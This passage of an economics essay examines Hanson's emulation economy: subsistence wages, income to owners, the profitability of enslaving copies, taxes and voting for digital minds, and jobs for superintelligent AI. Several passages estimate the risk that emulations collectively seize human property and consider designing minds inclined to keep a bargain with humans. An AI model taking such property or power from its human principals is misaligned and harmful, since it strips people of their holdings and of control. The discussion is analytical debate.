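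In his review, McCluskey put the chance of Hanson's scenario at much less than 50 percent, but he still thought it valuable to work out. He was least sure of the assumption that emulations would experience many centuries before anyone built human-level AI from scratch. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had come in 20 years, and they typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. At that rate, getting all the way there would take two to four centuries. AI has since advanced far faster, especially in programming, so AI built from scratch might take over much of the software work before there are any emulated programmers.

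## Who would receive the income

Emulations on near-subsistence wages spend almost all their pay on hardware, power and cooling, and the emulations who work for the suppliers of these do the same. The money stops being spent this way mainly when it reaches people who own assets such as hardware, land, power stations, patents or other people's debts. In the two-product economy of processors and electricity, half of the output was profit for the owners.

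Hanson's growth model gives a rough split of income for a whole economy. Computers earn 27 percent of output and other capital earns 50 percent, which leaves 23 percent for land and anything else in limited supply. The computers' 27 percent includes the emulations' wages, because a mind that earns only enough to pay the rent on its hardware passes that money to the hardware's owner.

### Loans, rents and royalties

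Much of a copy's wage could go to whoever financed her. The contract lawyer's copies settled for $12,000 a year and used $6,000 of it to repay the loan on their hardware. In Extropy, Hanson suggested that a lender might share the risk with the copy, as in a joint investment. He thought that people who were never copied could still get richer overall if they held shares in the lending firms. Lenders would collect more in total as minds multiplied, but competition between them would keep the return on each loan close to the general rate of interest.

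Competing factories would hold down hardware rents in the same way, but owners of land and good energy sites could charge more as the economy grew.

The scanned person might expect a royalty on each copy, but if the scan destroys the brain, the money would go to the heirs, the clan or the company that paid for the scan. Competition from the next-best clan, if there is one, also limits the royalty to a few percent of the wage. *Bryan Caplan on the economics of Star Trek replicators* (Utopia, You Are Standing in It) quotes Caplan's answer for an inventor with a patent on artificial workers. The inventor would make fewer of them than buyers wanted, to keep the price above cost, so human wages would fall but not to zero. If only one company knew how to scan brains, it could do the same.

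Hanson worried in 1994 that the earliest scans would have a lasting advantage. If scanning were very expensive compared with copying, billions of copies of a few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. They would already have experience and a reputation when rivals arrived. He concluded that delaying the technology would increase inequality, because hardware would keep getting cheaper during the delay. That follows only if scanning stays expensive in the meantime, as it might under a political ban on brain research.

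### A mind that earns 100

Suppose a mind's work earns 100 a year and running it costs 60. Who receives the other 40 depends on the mind's legal position. In the table, a creator who paid for the indebted mind's training collects 30 a year in return. The owned mind gains nothing by working well, so it earns only 90, and its owner spends 5 on guarding it. (The 30, the 5 and the lost output are invented.)

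| | Earnings | Running cost | Guarding | Creator or owner receives | Mind keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no debt | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| In debt to its creator | 100 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Owned | 90 | 60 | 5 | 25 | 0 |

On these figures, the creator does better as a lender than as an owner. Ownership continues after a debt would have ended, but at 50 percent interest the income from those later years is worth almost nothing today.

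In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes several arrangements between total control and freedom. An owner can direct a slave's every action under threat of pain, as on a galley or in a mine. He can leave the slave some discretion and earnings, as owners of household slaves often did. He can let the slave live freely while paying off a debt, or sell the slave's freedom to the slave or the slave's friends. Hanson expects most emulations to do complex work, for which close control is inefficient, and concludes that "debt should be good enough".

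### When slavery would pay

An owner gains from slavery only the part of a free worker's wage that exceeds the cost of his keep. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson takes this point from the economist Paul Krugman, who used it in 2006 to explain Russian serfdom. Krugman wrote that serfdom had disappeared in crowded Europe by 1300, when a free labourer cost little more than his keep. Russian landowners bound their peasants to the land in the 16th century, after gunpowder had opened the steppe to settlement. Land was then plentiful, and free peasants could have demanded high wages.

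If copying pushes the wage in the example from 100 down to 66, a free mind keeps 6 a year after running costs. An owned mind that produces a tenth less earns 59.4, and its owner loses 5.6 a year after paying to run and guard it. Hanson made a similar point in the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. When commenters discussed whether employers would look for workers willing to donate their wages to the firm, he replied that near subsistence "there's not much to donate".

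Enslaving emulations is much more profitable when wages are well above running cost. Hanson's example is an emulation that costs $10 a year to run and could earn $100. Even after losing a tenth of the output and spending $5 on guarding, an enslaver would make a $75 profit. Hanson therefore warned that minimum wages and limits on copying would encourage hidden copies, which might be stolen and enslaved. He thought letting wages fall would protect emulations better than inspections would.

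The temptation would also exist without any regulation, because a thief doesn't have to pay for a stolen copy's training. If a clan spreads $500,000 of training over only 100 lawyers, each must earn at least $15,000 a year, and a thief who lost a tenth of that would make $3,500 before the cost of guarding. With a million copies, training adds only 50 cents to the wage, and the thief would lose money. Specialists with few copies would therefore be in the most danger. So would the first emulations, because an owner whose lawyer could still earn nearly $60,000 would make about $44,000. Slavery would be most profitable before copying had lowered wages, and perhaps before any court had decided whether an emulation is a person.

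Caplan's argument that emulations would be enslaved depends heavily on those early years. On his blog, Bet On It, he argued that most people would feel little sympathy for emulations, so the law would not protect them, and that their human creators would decide whom to copy and on what terms. Hanson replied in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that the first scans would destroy the brain, so nobody would volunteer without expecting decent treatment, and the alternative would be to kill people against their will.

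That protects volunteers if nobody deceives them. But cryonics patients, who are frozen after death in the hope of revival, cannot bargain, and Hanson also suggested in 1994 that many of the first emulations might be cryonics patients if it was easier to get permission to experiment on their brains.

Hanson's argument also depends on control being expensive. If owners could control minds without guards or lost output, as Caplan thinks they could, slavery would be profitable whenever wages exceeded the cost of running a mind. A reader of *The Future of Slavery* pointed out that an owner could punish one mind harshly during training and then copy it, spreading the cost of control over every copy. But the same reader thought this would rarely make the difference, because even a tiny loss of output wipes out a margin of a fraction of a percent.

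Hanson wrote that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, about 10 percent in the Roman Empire and the American South. But in the American slave states, the 1860 census counted nearly 4 million slaves among about 12 million people, or roughly a third. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that Hanson's review of the literature was too quick and that some of his statements were wrong.

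### How humans could grow rich without working

Humans would begin the era owning nearly everything. In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan reported that he and Hanson agreed that wages would fall to subsistence for humans and machines alike, but that humans would also own land, capital and robots. Caplan summed this up as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who argued that growing populations become richer. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* objected that he had described plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, as Karl Marx had. The objection is fair, because the slogan is true only of people who own something.

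Suppose a woman has $100,000 in a fund that holds a slice of the whole economy. In Hanson's growth model, the fund earns about 50 percent a year while output grows 45 percent. If she spends 5 percent of the fund each year, the fund grows as fast as the economy. She spends $5,000 in the first year, and ten years later she has $9 million and spends $450,000. If she spends 10 percent a year instead, she has about $5.5 million after ten years, and her share of the economy has shrunk by almost two fifths.

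In an ordinary economy, such returns would not last. Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* holds the number of workers fixed, so each additional machine adds less than the one before and the return on capital falls. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* compares this to giving a third hammer to somebody with two hands. With emulations, owners could buy more workers along with the machines, so returns would stay high until land or energy ran short.

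People who own nothing would have only their wages, which in the 45 percent case fall from $60,000 to $1,875 in ten years. Hanson (2016) says in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* that humans without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. Saving early would help, because $20,000 put aside in the first year at 50 percent interest and left alone would be worth about $1.8 million nine years later.

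In 1994, Hanson advised people to diversify, perhaps by selling part of their future wages in exchange for shares in a fund. They would have to do this well in advance, because once everybody expected wages to collapse, nobody would pay much for a share of them. He expected that some people would not do this and would later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

*Life after work*, published by Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work, offers Qatar as a model. Migrants make up about 94 percent of the country's workforce, and its citizens live very well, with minimum pensions worth more than $5,700 a month. But Qatari citizens also control the government that pays those pensions.

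### Bostrom's idle humans

Bostrom describes a poorer version of this retirement. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, he imagines that most humans might be "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", perhaps unable to afford any of the anti-ageing medicine, virtual reality and superintelligent machines around them. *Superintelligence 18* argues that this is not especially likely, because humans with some investments should do well unless they lose their property or their population grows enormously.

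They could also become poor by spending too much, even with their property intact. If the woman with $100,000 spends her entire return, her income stays at $50,000 a year. Suppose her food costs $3,000, of which half is rent for farmland, and that rent rises as fast as output. Food would then take her whole income in less than eight years. Owners' income keeps pace with the price of land only if they reinvest most of it.

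Whether farmland would become so expensive depends on how much of it emulations wanted. Hanson expects them to live in a few dense cities. He thinks they could easily buy the rest of the Earth but would not bother, as long as they had enough energy, raw materials and cooling. Food would then stay cheap until the economy needed large areas for solar panels.

### Whether humans would keep their property

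All of this assumes that emulations, who would do nearly all the work and vastly outnumber humans, would respect human property. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls this "a reasonable hope". Today's workers do not kill retired people and take their savings, partly because this would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone relies on, and partly because they have retired friends and relatives. Emulations might hold back for the same reasons if they shared institutions and social ties with humans.

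Caplan replied on Econlib that emulations would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of them had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, he calculated, the chance per human year would be about 40 percent. The arithmetic is

1 − 0.995^102 ≈ 0.40

so he was assuming about a hundred generations a year. Over two years, the longest that Hanson expects the era to last, the risk would be 64 percent.

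Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that offering a reasonable hope is different from telling people not to worry, and that he could say little about what would happen after the first year or two. Caplan was not satisfied, and asked in a rejoinder on Econlib whether his calculation was wrong and, if so, why.

The risk could be higher for at least two reasons, one of which is speed. An emulation that runs a thousand times faster than a human gets through about 33 generations of 30 years in a calendar year, which gives a risk of 15 percent for that year. At 55 times human speed, which would suit an economy that doubled every 18 months, the risk is about 1 percent a year.

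The other is that the calculation treats the risk in each generation as independent. Suppose instead that there is a one in ten chance that emulations are the kind of people who would seize human property. If they are, the risk is 5 percent per generation, and if they aren't, there is no risk. The first generation's risk is still 0.5 percent, but the total after 102 generations is only about 10 percent, because most of the uncertainty is about what emulations are like.

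Caplan also gave a reason to expect the risk to grow. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, he wrote that within a few generations emulations would have their own identity and social networks, while humans would contribute nothing to the economy and still hold most of the wealth. Hanson noticed a similar danger in 1994. He argued that short people don't rise up and kill tall people, because some of their best friends are tall and because another group, such as blond people, might be next, but that violence is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore advised against banishing emulations or treating them as property. Yet he also expects humans to live far from the inhospitable emulation cities, so the social ties he relies on could weaken quickly.

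He does name retired emulations as one likely ally for humans. They would run slowly, own savings and have little power, so a revolution that took human property would threaten them too.

Caplan doesn't expect emulations to seize human property, because he thinks employers would copy only docile people. He thinks emulations would own nothing and humans would hold all the wealth forever. Hanson estimates in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the human share of income would slowly fall. If Caplan is right about docility, human property is safest, but most emulations are slaves. If emulations are as human as Hanson thinks, their respect for human property depends on institutions that would have to last for what feels to them like thousands of years.

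### Taxes and transfers

A government that wanted to help the poor would first have to decide who they were. Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes argued about this by email in 2006. Hughes called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" and wanted a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He also welcomed the idea of giving everyone shares in investment funds. Hanson replied that he could not tell whom Hughes would tax and whom he would pay. The invented figures below illustrate the difficulty, assuming running costs have fallen to $1,000.

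| | Yearly income | Cost of staying alive | Income ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human with a small fund | $4,000 | $5,000 | 0.8 |
| One emulated lawyer | $1,100 | $1,000 | 1.1 |
| Her clan of a million copies | $1.1 billion | $1 billion | 1.1 |

The lawyer is the poorest per head, but only the human cannot afford to live. The clan as a whole is very rich.

Hanson conceded that his tax on copies would move money from the poor lawyer to humans with higher incomes. In *Em Redistribution*, on Overcoming Bias, he expects an ordinary income tax that included humans to move money from humans to emulations, because the typical emulation would be poorer in dollars than the poorest human. If the government allowed for the higher human cost of living, it might press people who needed help to become emulations, who are cheaper to support.

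But the lawyer might bear little of a tax on copies. If her clan makes copies only when each can earn $1,100 after tax, a $100 tax raises the wage it demands to $1,200. Employers, and through them the owners of capital and land, bear the tax, and the clan makes fewer copies. Hanson counted the copies it doesn't make as the poorest of all, but many people would deny that someone who never exists can be poor.

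In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) examine an equal basic income for everyone. Paying $10,000 a year to each of a billion people would cost $10 trillion. If 100 billion emulations then qualified, the same money would pay everyone $99. A government could avoid this by favouring humans or limiting copying. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes a new mind might have to post a bond large enough to support it, or obtain a permit under a quota. They argue that such rules need not be prejudiced, since human societies would surely adopt them if people could produce a baby every few minutes.

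Voting raises the same problem, because with one vote per mind, emulations could rewrite tax and property law. Shulman and Bostrom mention a rule under which people who copied themselves must share their vote with the copies. Commenters on *Superintelligence 18* similarly proposed giving each family of copies one basic income and a fixed number of votes. Others objected that somebody would have to decide when a copy had changed enough to leave the family, and what would protect it from the other members until then.

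Taxes on human investments could rise even without a new constitution. One reader on Overcoming Bias expected tax increases to take a long time, because the public would have to recognise emulations as needy and legislators would have to overcome rich investors. But emulated legislators running at a thousand times human speed would get through a year of debate in about nine hours.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99 percent of all resources and humans keep 0.01 percent. The minds would lose almost nothing, and humans could still become far richer. Output would have to grow 10,000-fold before the human share matched everything the world produces today, which would take about 20 years at 45 percent growth. If energy use grew at the same rate, the economy would by then need slightly more than all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so humans would end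 up richer than they are now only if the economy used energy more efficiently or expanded into space.

Such a bargain would be hard to keep once humans were a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of minds that want to uphold it, and ask whether it would be wrong to design minds with that preference. If Hanson is right that emulations can be tweaked only slightly, nobody could design them that way, but the people choosing whom to scan could favour those who keep their promises.

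## What work superintelligent minds could do

Almost every worker described so far is a copy of a human. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects technicians to find only "a limited set of tweaks" to an emulated mind, because they will still understand brains poorly. He also expects other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. If either expectation is wrong, some workers could be superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. An emulated lawyer's day is fairly easy to imagine, but it is much harder to say what anyone would pay a superintelligent mind to do, or whether emulations could find work alongside it.

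### Whether emulations or AI come first

According to McCluskey's review, Hanson allows for tweaks that at most double an emulation's IQ, and expects even those to have little effect on his analysis. McCluskey doubted that this would convince many sceptics, and noted that Hanson's limit would need only a small adjustment for a tweaked emulation of a bonobo to become superhuman. Nobody can test the limit until an emulation exists.

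Hanson's expectation about AI has held up much worse. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates varied by the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

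People still supplied most of the ideas. According to Infobae's summary of the report, the researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came two months later, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would lead in ideas for much longer.

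In mathematics, AI has already gone beyond what human experts had managed. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which held that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) includes an interview by the news agency AFP with the two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis about 25 years earlier and are helping to organise an independent review. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reported that an OpenAI model had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes an Anthropic model's proof of Valiant's conjecture, that no efficient shortcut exists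 for a calculation called the permanent.

Hanson has long argued that excitement about AI runs ahead of progress. He told The Blaze that AI with general human ability probably won't arrive until 2150. Impressive demonstrations persuaded him to leave graduate school for AI research in 1983, and he says similar ones have appeared every decade since 1950. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said the current boom looks no different from earlier ones. That comparison is now hard to defend, because the current boom has produced programs that did half of a laboratory's short research tasks, and earlier booms did not.

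On his blog Bayesian Investor, McCluskey had already put the chance that Hanson was basically right about the timing of other AI at about 15 percent. Since a human emulation is probably still decades away, designed AI now looks very likely to come first. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 people in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields, suggests that most experts on conscious machines expect the same order. Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected AI based on machine learning to be capable of it first.

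### Why Hanson thinks emulations would still find work

Hanson's reply in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post on Overcoming Bias, does not require emulations to come first. He observes that old technologies often survive alongside new ones. Air conditioning took over most buildings in rich, hot places, but people still walk, wear wool and build with wood. An old technology lasts longest when its uses vary widely and the new one is much better at some of them than at others. Mental work is extremely varied, so he expects brains to keep some of it long after computers do most of it.

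Human brains are at a general disadvantage because their hardware does not improve while computers get cheaper. Emulation would remove this disadvantage, since brain software and artificial software would run on the same machines. Hanson predicts that emulations would take back many jobs that humans had recently lost to computers. He also thinks brain software is unusually well integrated, whereas engineers build artificial software from separate modules, which makes it faster to write but also makes it decay sooner.

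He adds that no single team is likely to invent general AI in one leap, since progress in computer science has mostly come in small steps. He thinks his book would be a useful guide even if emulations earned only 10 percent of world income soon after they appeared. He has raised his estimate of the chance of that from the book's figure of at least 5 percent to 80 percent.

Current prices give this argument some support. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October at list prices, and Infobae reports that each researcher ran about 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day. If an agent-workday is eight hours, that is roughly $50 an hour, although the calculation mixes a median with what is probably an average. On 2026 chips, an emulation that needed 10^15 operations a second would cost $3.20 per hour worked. The comparison favors the emulation, because it omits most of the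 memory she would need and because an agent can do more in an hour than a person can. AI also has decades to get cheaper before emulations exist.

Hanson's claim about variety is the weak point. He wrote when each AI system did one narrow job, so replacing people meant building thousands of different systems. The same few models now write code, prove theorems and monitor experiments. Their success rates still vary a lot by task, as he would predict, but have been rising quickly.

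### What carries over to minds unlike ours

Much of the economics in *The Age of Em* depends only on software that can do the work and that anyone can copy, but other parts depend on a worker with a human past.

| Result | Does it hold for designed AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The price of work falls towards running cost | Yes, if several suppliers are about equally good | Another copy costs only its hardware and power |
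| Training adds almost nothing to the cost of a copy | Yes, in mass occupations | A million copies share the expense |
| Hardware and energy each take half the cost on ideal reversible machines | Yes | The rule is about the machines |
| Output doubles every year or two | Yes | Machines make more machines |
| Copying depends on finding willing people | No | The owner decides |
| Half of running cost pays for sleep and leisure | No | The software needs neither |
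| Workers respect human property out of habit and friendship | No | The habit comes from a human life |

The result about wages becomes more certain, because it no longer depends on even a small minority who accept a bare living. But a designed AI normally gets no wage. Customers pay its owner, and competition between owners lowers the price. If only one company had a system that good, it could charge for its lead over the next best system, just as the best clan could.

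### Research and design

A buyer will pay for extra ability only if a cheaper mind would do the job worse. A competent clerk can check an invoice, so a buyer has no reason to pay a genius more to do it. Extra ability is worth more in research, because one mind may solve a problem that a thousand weaker ones cannot, and anyone can then use the answer. OpenAI put about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier-Stokes problem, at a cost of millions of dollars.

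The amount of this work would depend on how quickly it gets harder. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that where people have measured it, useful progress grows roughly as the square root of the number of researchers, so four times as many researchers would make progress only about twice as fast.

Hanson was answering people who expected emulations to invent better AI almost at once. In their example, a million emulations, each 100 times as good as an average researcher, run at a million times human speed. That is 10^11 times the effort of a thousand ordinary researchers, so the emulations would do in a tenth of a second what would take those researchers three centuries. If progress grows with the square root of effort, they would still need only about eight hours. Hanson's better reply is that the hardware would be too expensive. A million minds at that speed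 need as much hardware as a trillion at human speed, which at $15,000 each would cost about 130 years of present world output.

Smaller research budgets follow the same pattern. Suppose a firm spends $10 billion a year on chips, and each new design cuts that bill by a tenth for one year before rivals copy it. The thinking for the first design costs $50 million, and the cost doubles with each later design. The fourth costs $400 million and saves $729 million. The fifth would cost $800 million and save $656 million, so the firm stops at four. If its chip bill were $100 billion, it would stop at seven.

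On these invented figures, a market ten times larger pays for only three more designs. Research would therefore employ many superintelligent minds in a fast-growing economy and fewer once growth slowed. Physical limits would end some lines of work, since no design can erase a bit with less than Landauer's minimum energy. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) suggests that fields such as mathematics and biochemistry could absorb almost unlimited computing. They probably could, but only if someone valued each further result enough to pay for it.

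### Running production

A better manager is worth at most the difference between what an economy makes and what it could make. In the economy that makes only processors and electricity, putting 70 of the 100 minds in processor factories instead of 80 meant that 25 fewer minds could run the next year. At $10,000 a mind, a planner who corrected the split would be worth up to $250,000. Even a superintelligent planner could add nothing once the split was right.

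Real firms change their products and suppliers all the time, so there would always be something to correct. Finding the best schedule for a large factory is also very hard, because there are so many possible schedules. Ryan Williams of MIT, who has long doubted the exponential time hypothesis, told AFP that its disproof, if confirmed, opens up the possibility of much more efficient computing in many areas, though it is still a theoretical result. If better methods made planning much easier, a firm might need a superintelligent mind to invent the method but only ordinary software to use it every day.

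Superintelligent minds would also lack some information. However clever a planner is, a supplier can mislead her about its costs if she relies on its account and cannot inspect the factory.

### Contests

In trading, computer security, persuasion and war, the value of a mind depends on how good the other side's mind is. If two trading firms compete for a profit of $100, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending on thinking, each does best by spending $25. Now suppose that one firm, and then both, hire minds that are ten times as effective per dollar.

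| | A spends | A's chance of winning | A's expected gain | B spends | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use ordinary minds | $25 | 50% | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Only A uses better minds | $8 | 91% | $83 | $8 | $1 |
| Both use better minds | $25 | 50% | $25 | $25 | $25 |

Firm A will pay a great deal to be first, and Firm B then has to follow. Once both have better minds, their relative positions are unchanged, but they have still spent half the prize on the contest. The waste grows with more rivals. Ten equal firms competing for the same $100 would spend $90 between them. The economist Gordon Tullock set out this kind of model in 1980 to describe lobbying.

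Contests could therefore keep superintelligent minds busy after research and planning had run short of profitable problems, because no side can safely stop competing. The size of the prize limits how much the sides will spend. Competing for fractions of a cent on each trade would support only a small industry, but a war over the solar system's energy could absorb most of the economy.

Some of this spending is useful, because trading makes prices more accurate and good defences protect things people value. Rivals could also agree to spend less, as countries do in arms treaties, if each could check that the others complied.

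### Serving the owners

The rest of the work could come from meeting the owners' wants, some of which would take little computing power. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for only about six hours a week, since people have limited time for friends. If eight billion people each had a virtual friend that used 10^15 operations a second for six hours a week, these friends would need about 3 × 10^23 operations a second on average. In Shiller's moderate forecast, the world's AI chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations a second by 2050, a hundred times as many.

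Other wishes have no natural limit. A hundred companions for each person, running day and night, would need about 25 times that forecast capacity. Owners might want longer lives, simulated societies to watch, or advice that took a million hours of thought. Shiller imagines people using 10,000 times as much computing as they do now on a picture or relationship advice, well past the point where most could see the improvement.

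Owners could also want understanding. According to Free Press Journal, the mathematician Terence Tao had hoped AI would serve mathematicians as a microscope serves biologists, but feared that it was producing answers without insight into why they work. A superintelligent mind might find steady work explaining what other minds had discovered. But if the owners were funds that never spent their profits, as in Alexander's ascended economy, nobody would buy any of this work.

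### When a weaker mind keeps its job

Comparative advantage means weaker workers would always have something useful to do, but an emulation takes up hardware that could run something else. For example, the same machine could run either a superintelligent mind or an emulated bookkeeper, where both minds can do research or accounts.

| One machine-hour running | Research, or | Sets of accounts |
|---|---|---|
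| A superintelligent mind | $100 | 10 |
| An emulated bookkeeper | $1 | 5 |

Doing a set of accounts costs the superintelligent mind $10 of lost research and the bookkeeper 20 cents, so the bookkeeper should do the accounts. A set can't sell for more than $10, because superintelligent minds would then switch to accounts. At five sets an hour, she can therefore earn at most $50 an hour. The owner of the machine she runs on could earn $100 an hour by running the superintelligent mind instead, so he charges her $100 an hour, which she can't afford.

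She keeps her job only if she gets more out of the machine than anything else would. If she could do 12 sets an hour, she would earn $120 at first. Owners would then load more copies of her until the price fell to $8.33 a set and each copy earned just the $100 rent. She would have work at subsistence pay, and her customers would benefit from her skill through lower prices.

A human bookkeeper is in a different position because nobody can load other software into her brain. If she does one set of books an hour, she can still sell it for $8.33, however capable the machines are. Whether that buys enough food depends on land and energy, which is the question Barnett raises.

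OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing and, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the exponential time hypothesis, told AFP that AI now looks set to do much or most of the solving in his field, leaving people to verify and explain, but only "until next year, when AI progresses further".

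### Whether anyone would hire a whole mind

An employer hires a bookkeeper to keep accounts and doesn't need her sense of humour. If separate programs could supply each mental skill, the employer might not hire a mind at all. A reader of Hanson's post gave the example of bank clerks, who had social relationships with their customers until cash machines replaced them.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined uploaded minds that could buy mental functions as firms buy services. An upload might rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts and a language module to put its thoughts into words. It might even let an executive module run its affairs according to the upload's goals. Uploads who kept doing these things for themselves would lose ground to those who bought the services. Bostrom worried that this could end in a world where nobody is conscious, which he compared to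 a Disneyland with no children.

Small savings would be enough to lead minds to share modules. Suppose language takes a tenth of a mind's hardware, but her job needs it for only one hour in a hundred. Sharing a language module with 99 others would cut her running cost by almost 10 percent. If wages are only 10 percent above running cost, a rival who made that saving could take her job.

Hanson's limit on tweaks is the main obstacle, since nobody could expect an emulated brain to work with its language removed. His view that brain software is remarkably well integrated supports this. A module would also need to know enough about the problem to be useful, and explaining it takes time. Designed AI faces fewer obstacles, because engineers can build its parts to fit together from the start. Bostrom thought that only a single authority able to overrule everyone else could reliably stop the process.

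Scott Alexander's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) argues that when minds compete without limit and can edit themselves and each other, competition removes everything that isn't productive, including love, art and hobbies. Agents could still depart from the best available action out of principle, but those that did would end up with fewer resources and eventually die out. The survivors might be tiny, fast and mostly reflexive, so that an outsider would see a region of space with odd physical laws. Alexander's one hope is that patterns in this activity might copy themselves, evolve and eventually think, much as life arose from chemistry. He warned readers that the second half of the essay was "total crackpottery".

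The first half deserves more weight, but it fits hired minds better than owners. A worker who costs 1 percent more than an identical rival gets no work, but an owner who spends 1 percent of his profit on art only gets richer a little more slowly. If profits are 100 percent a year, his holdings multiply by 1.99 while a rival's double. After 44 doublings, when the economy would be using the Sun's entire output, he would still have about 80 percent as much as the rival, so slower growth alone would not remove him before growth ended. Alexander allowed a million years for the process, and he also thought a single controlling power was more likely than endless competition.

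Shiller's estimates for the next few decades suggest that whole minds could be a small part of the economy even without such pressure. He counts an AI system as a digital mind to the extent that it has lasting goals, a stable personality, general intelligence, and the ability to learn and to act in its surroundings. On his scale, which runs up to 1, a virtual friend scores 0.87 and a virtual researcher 0.36. The systems with the most economic value may therefore be the least like persons. Companies would also have reason to avoid products that looked like slaves.

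He guesses that digital minds will use between 0.001 and 10 percent of the world's peak AI computing, and most plausibly between 0.001 and 0.1 percent. The rest would be idle or running specialised tools, perhaps under a few minds that supervise them. In his moderate forecast for 2050, with 10^15 operations a second for each mind, those shares would support the following numbers:

| Share of computing | Minds of human size |
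|---|---|
| 0.001% | 325,000 |
| 0.1% | 32.5 million |
| 10% | 3.25 billion |

Shiller says the limits of his range are not especially principled. He thinks the upper limit might be right if copying how the brain works, or training on human data, turns out to be one of the best ways to build general AI. Training on human writing did make today's models more person-like. He also assumes that AI mostly serves human needs, so his forecast does not describe an economy in which minds multiply for their own sake.

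If his lower figures are right, tools would use nearly all the hardware and energy. An economy could then spend as much on processors, power and cooling as Hanson's would, with perhaps a thousandth as many minds. Almost none of that spending would be anyone's living expenses, because a tool's owner pays its running costs.
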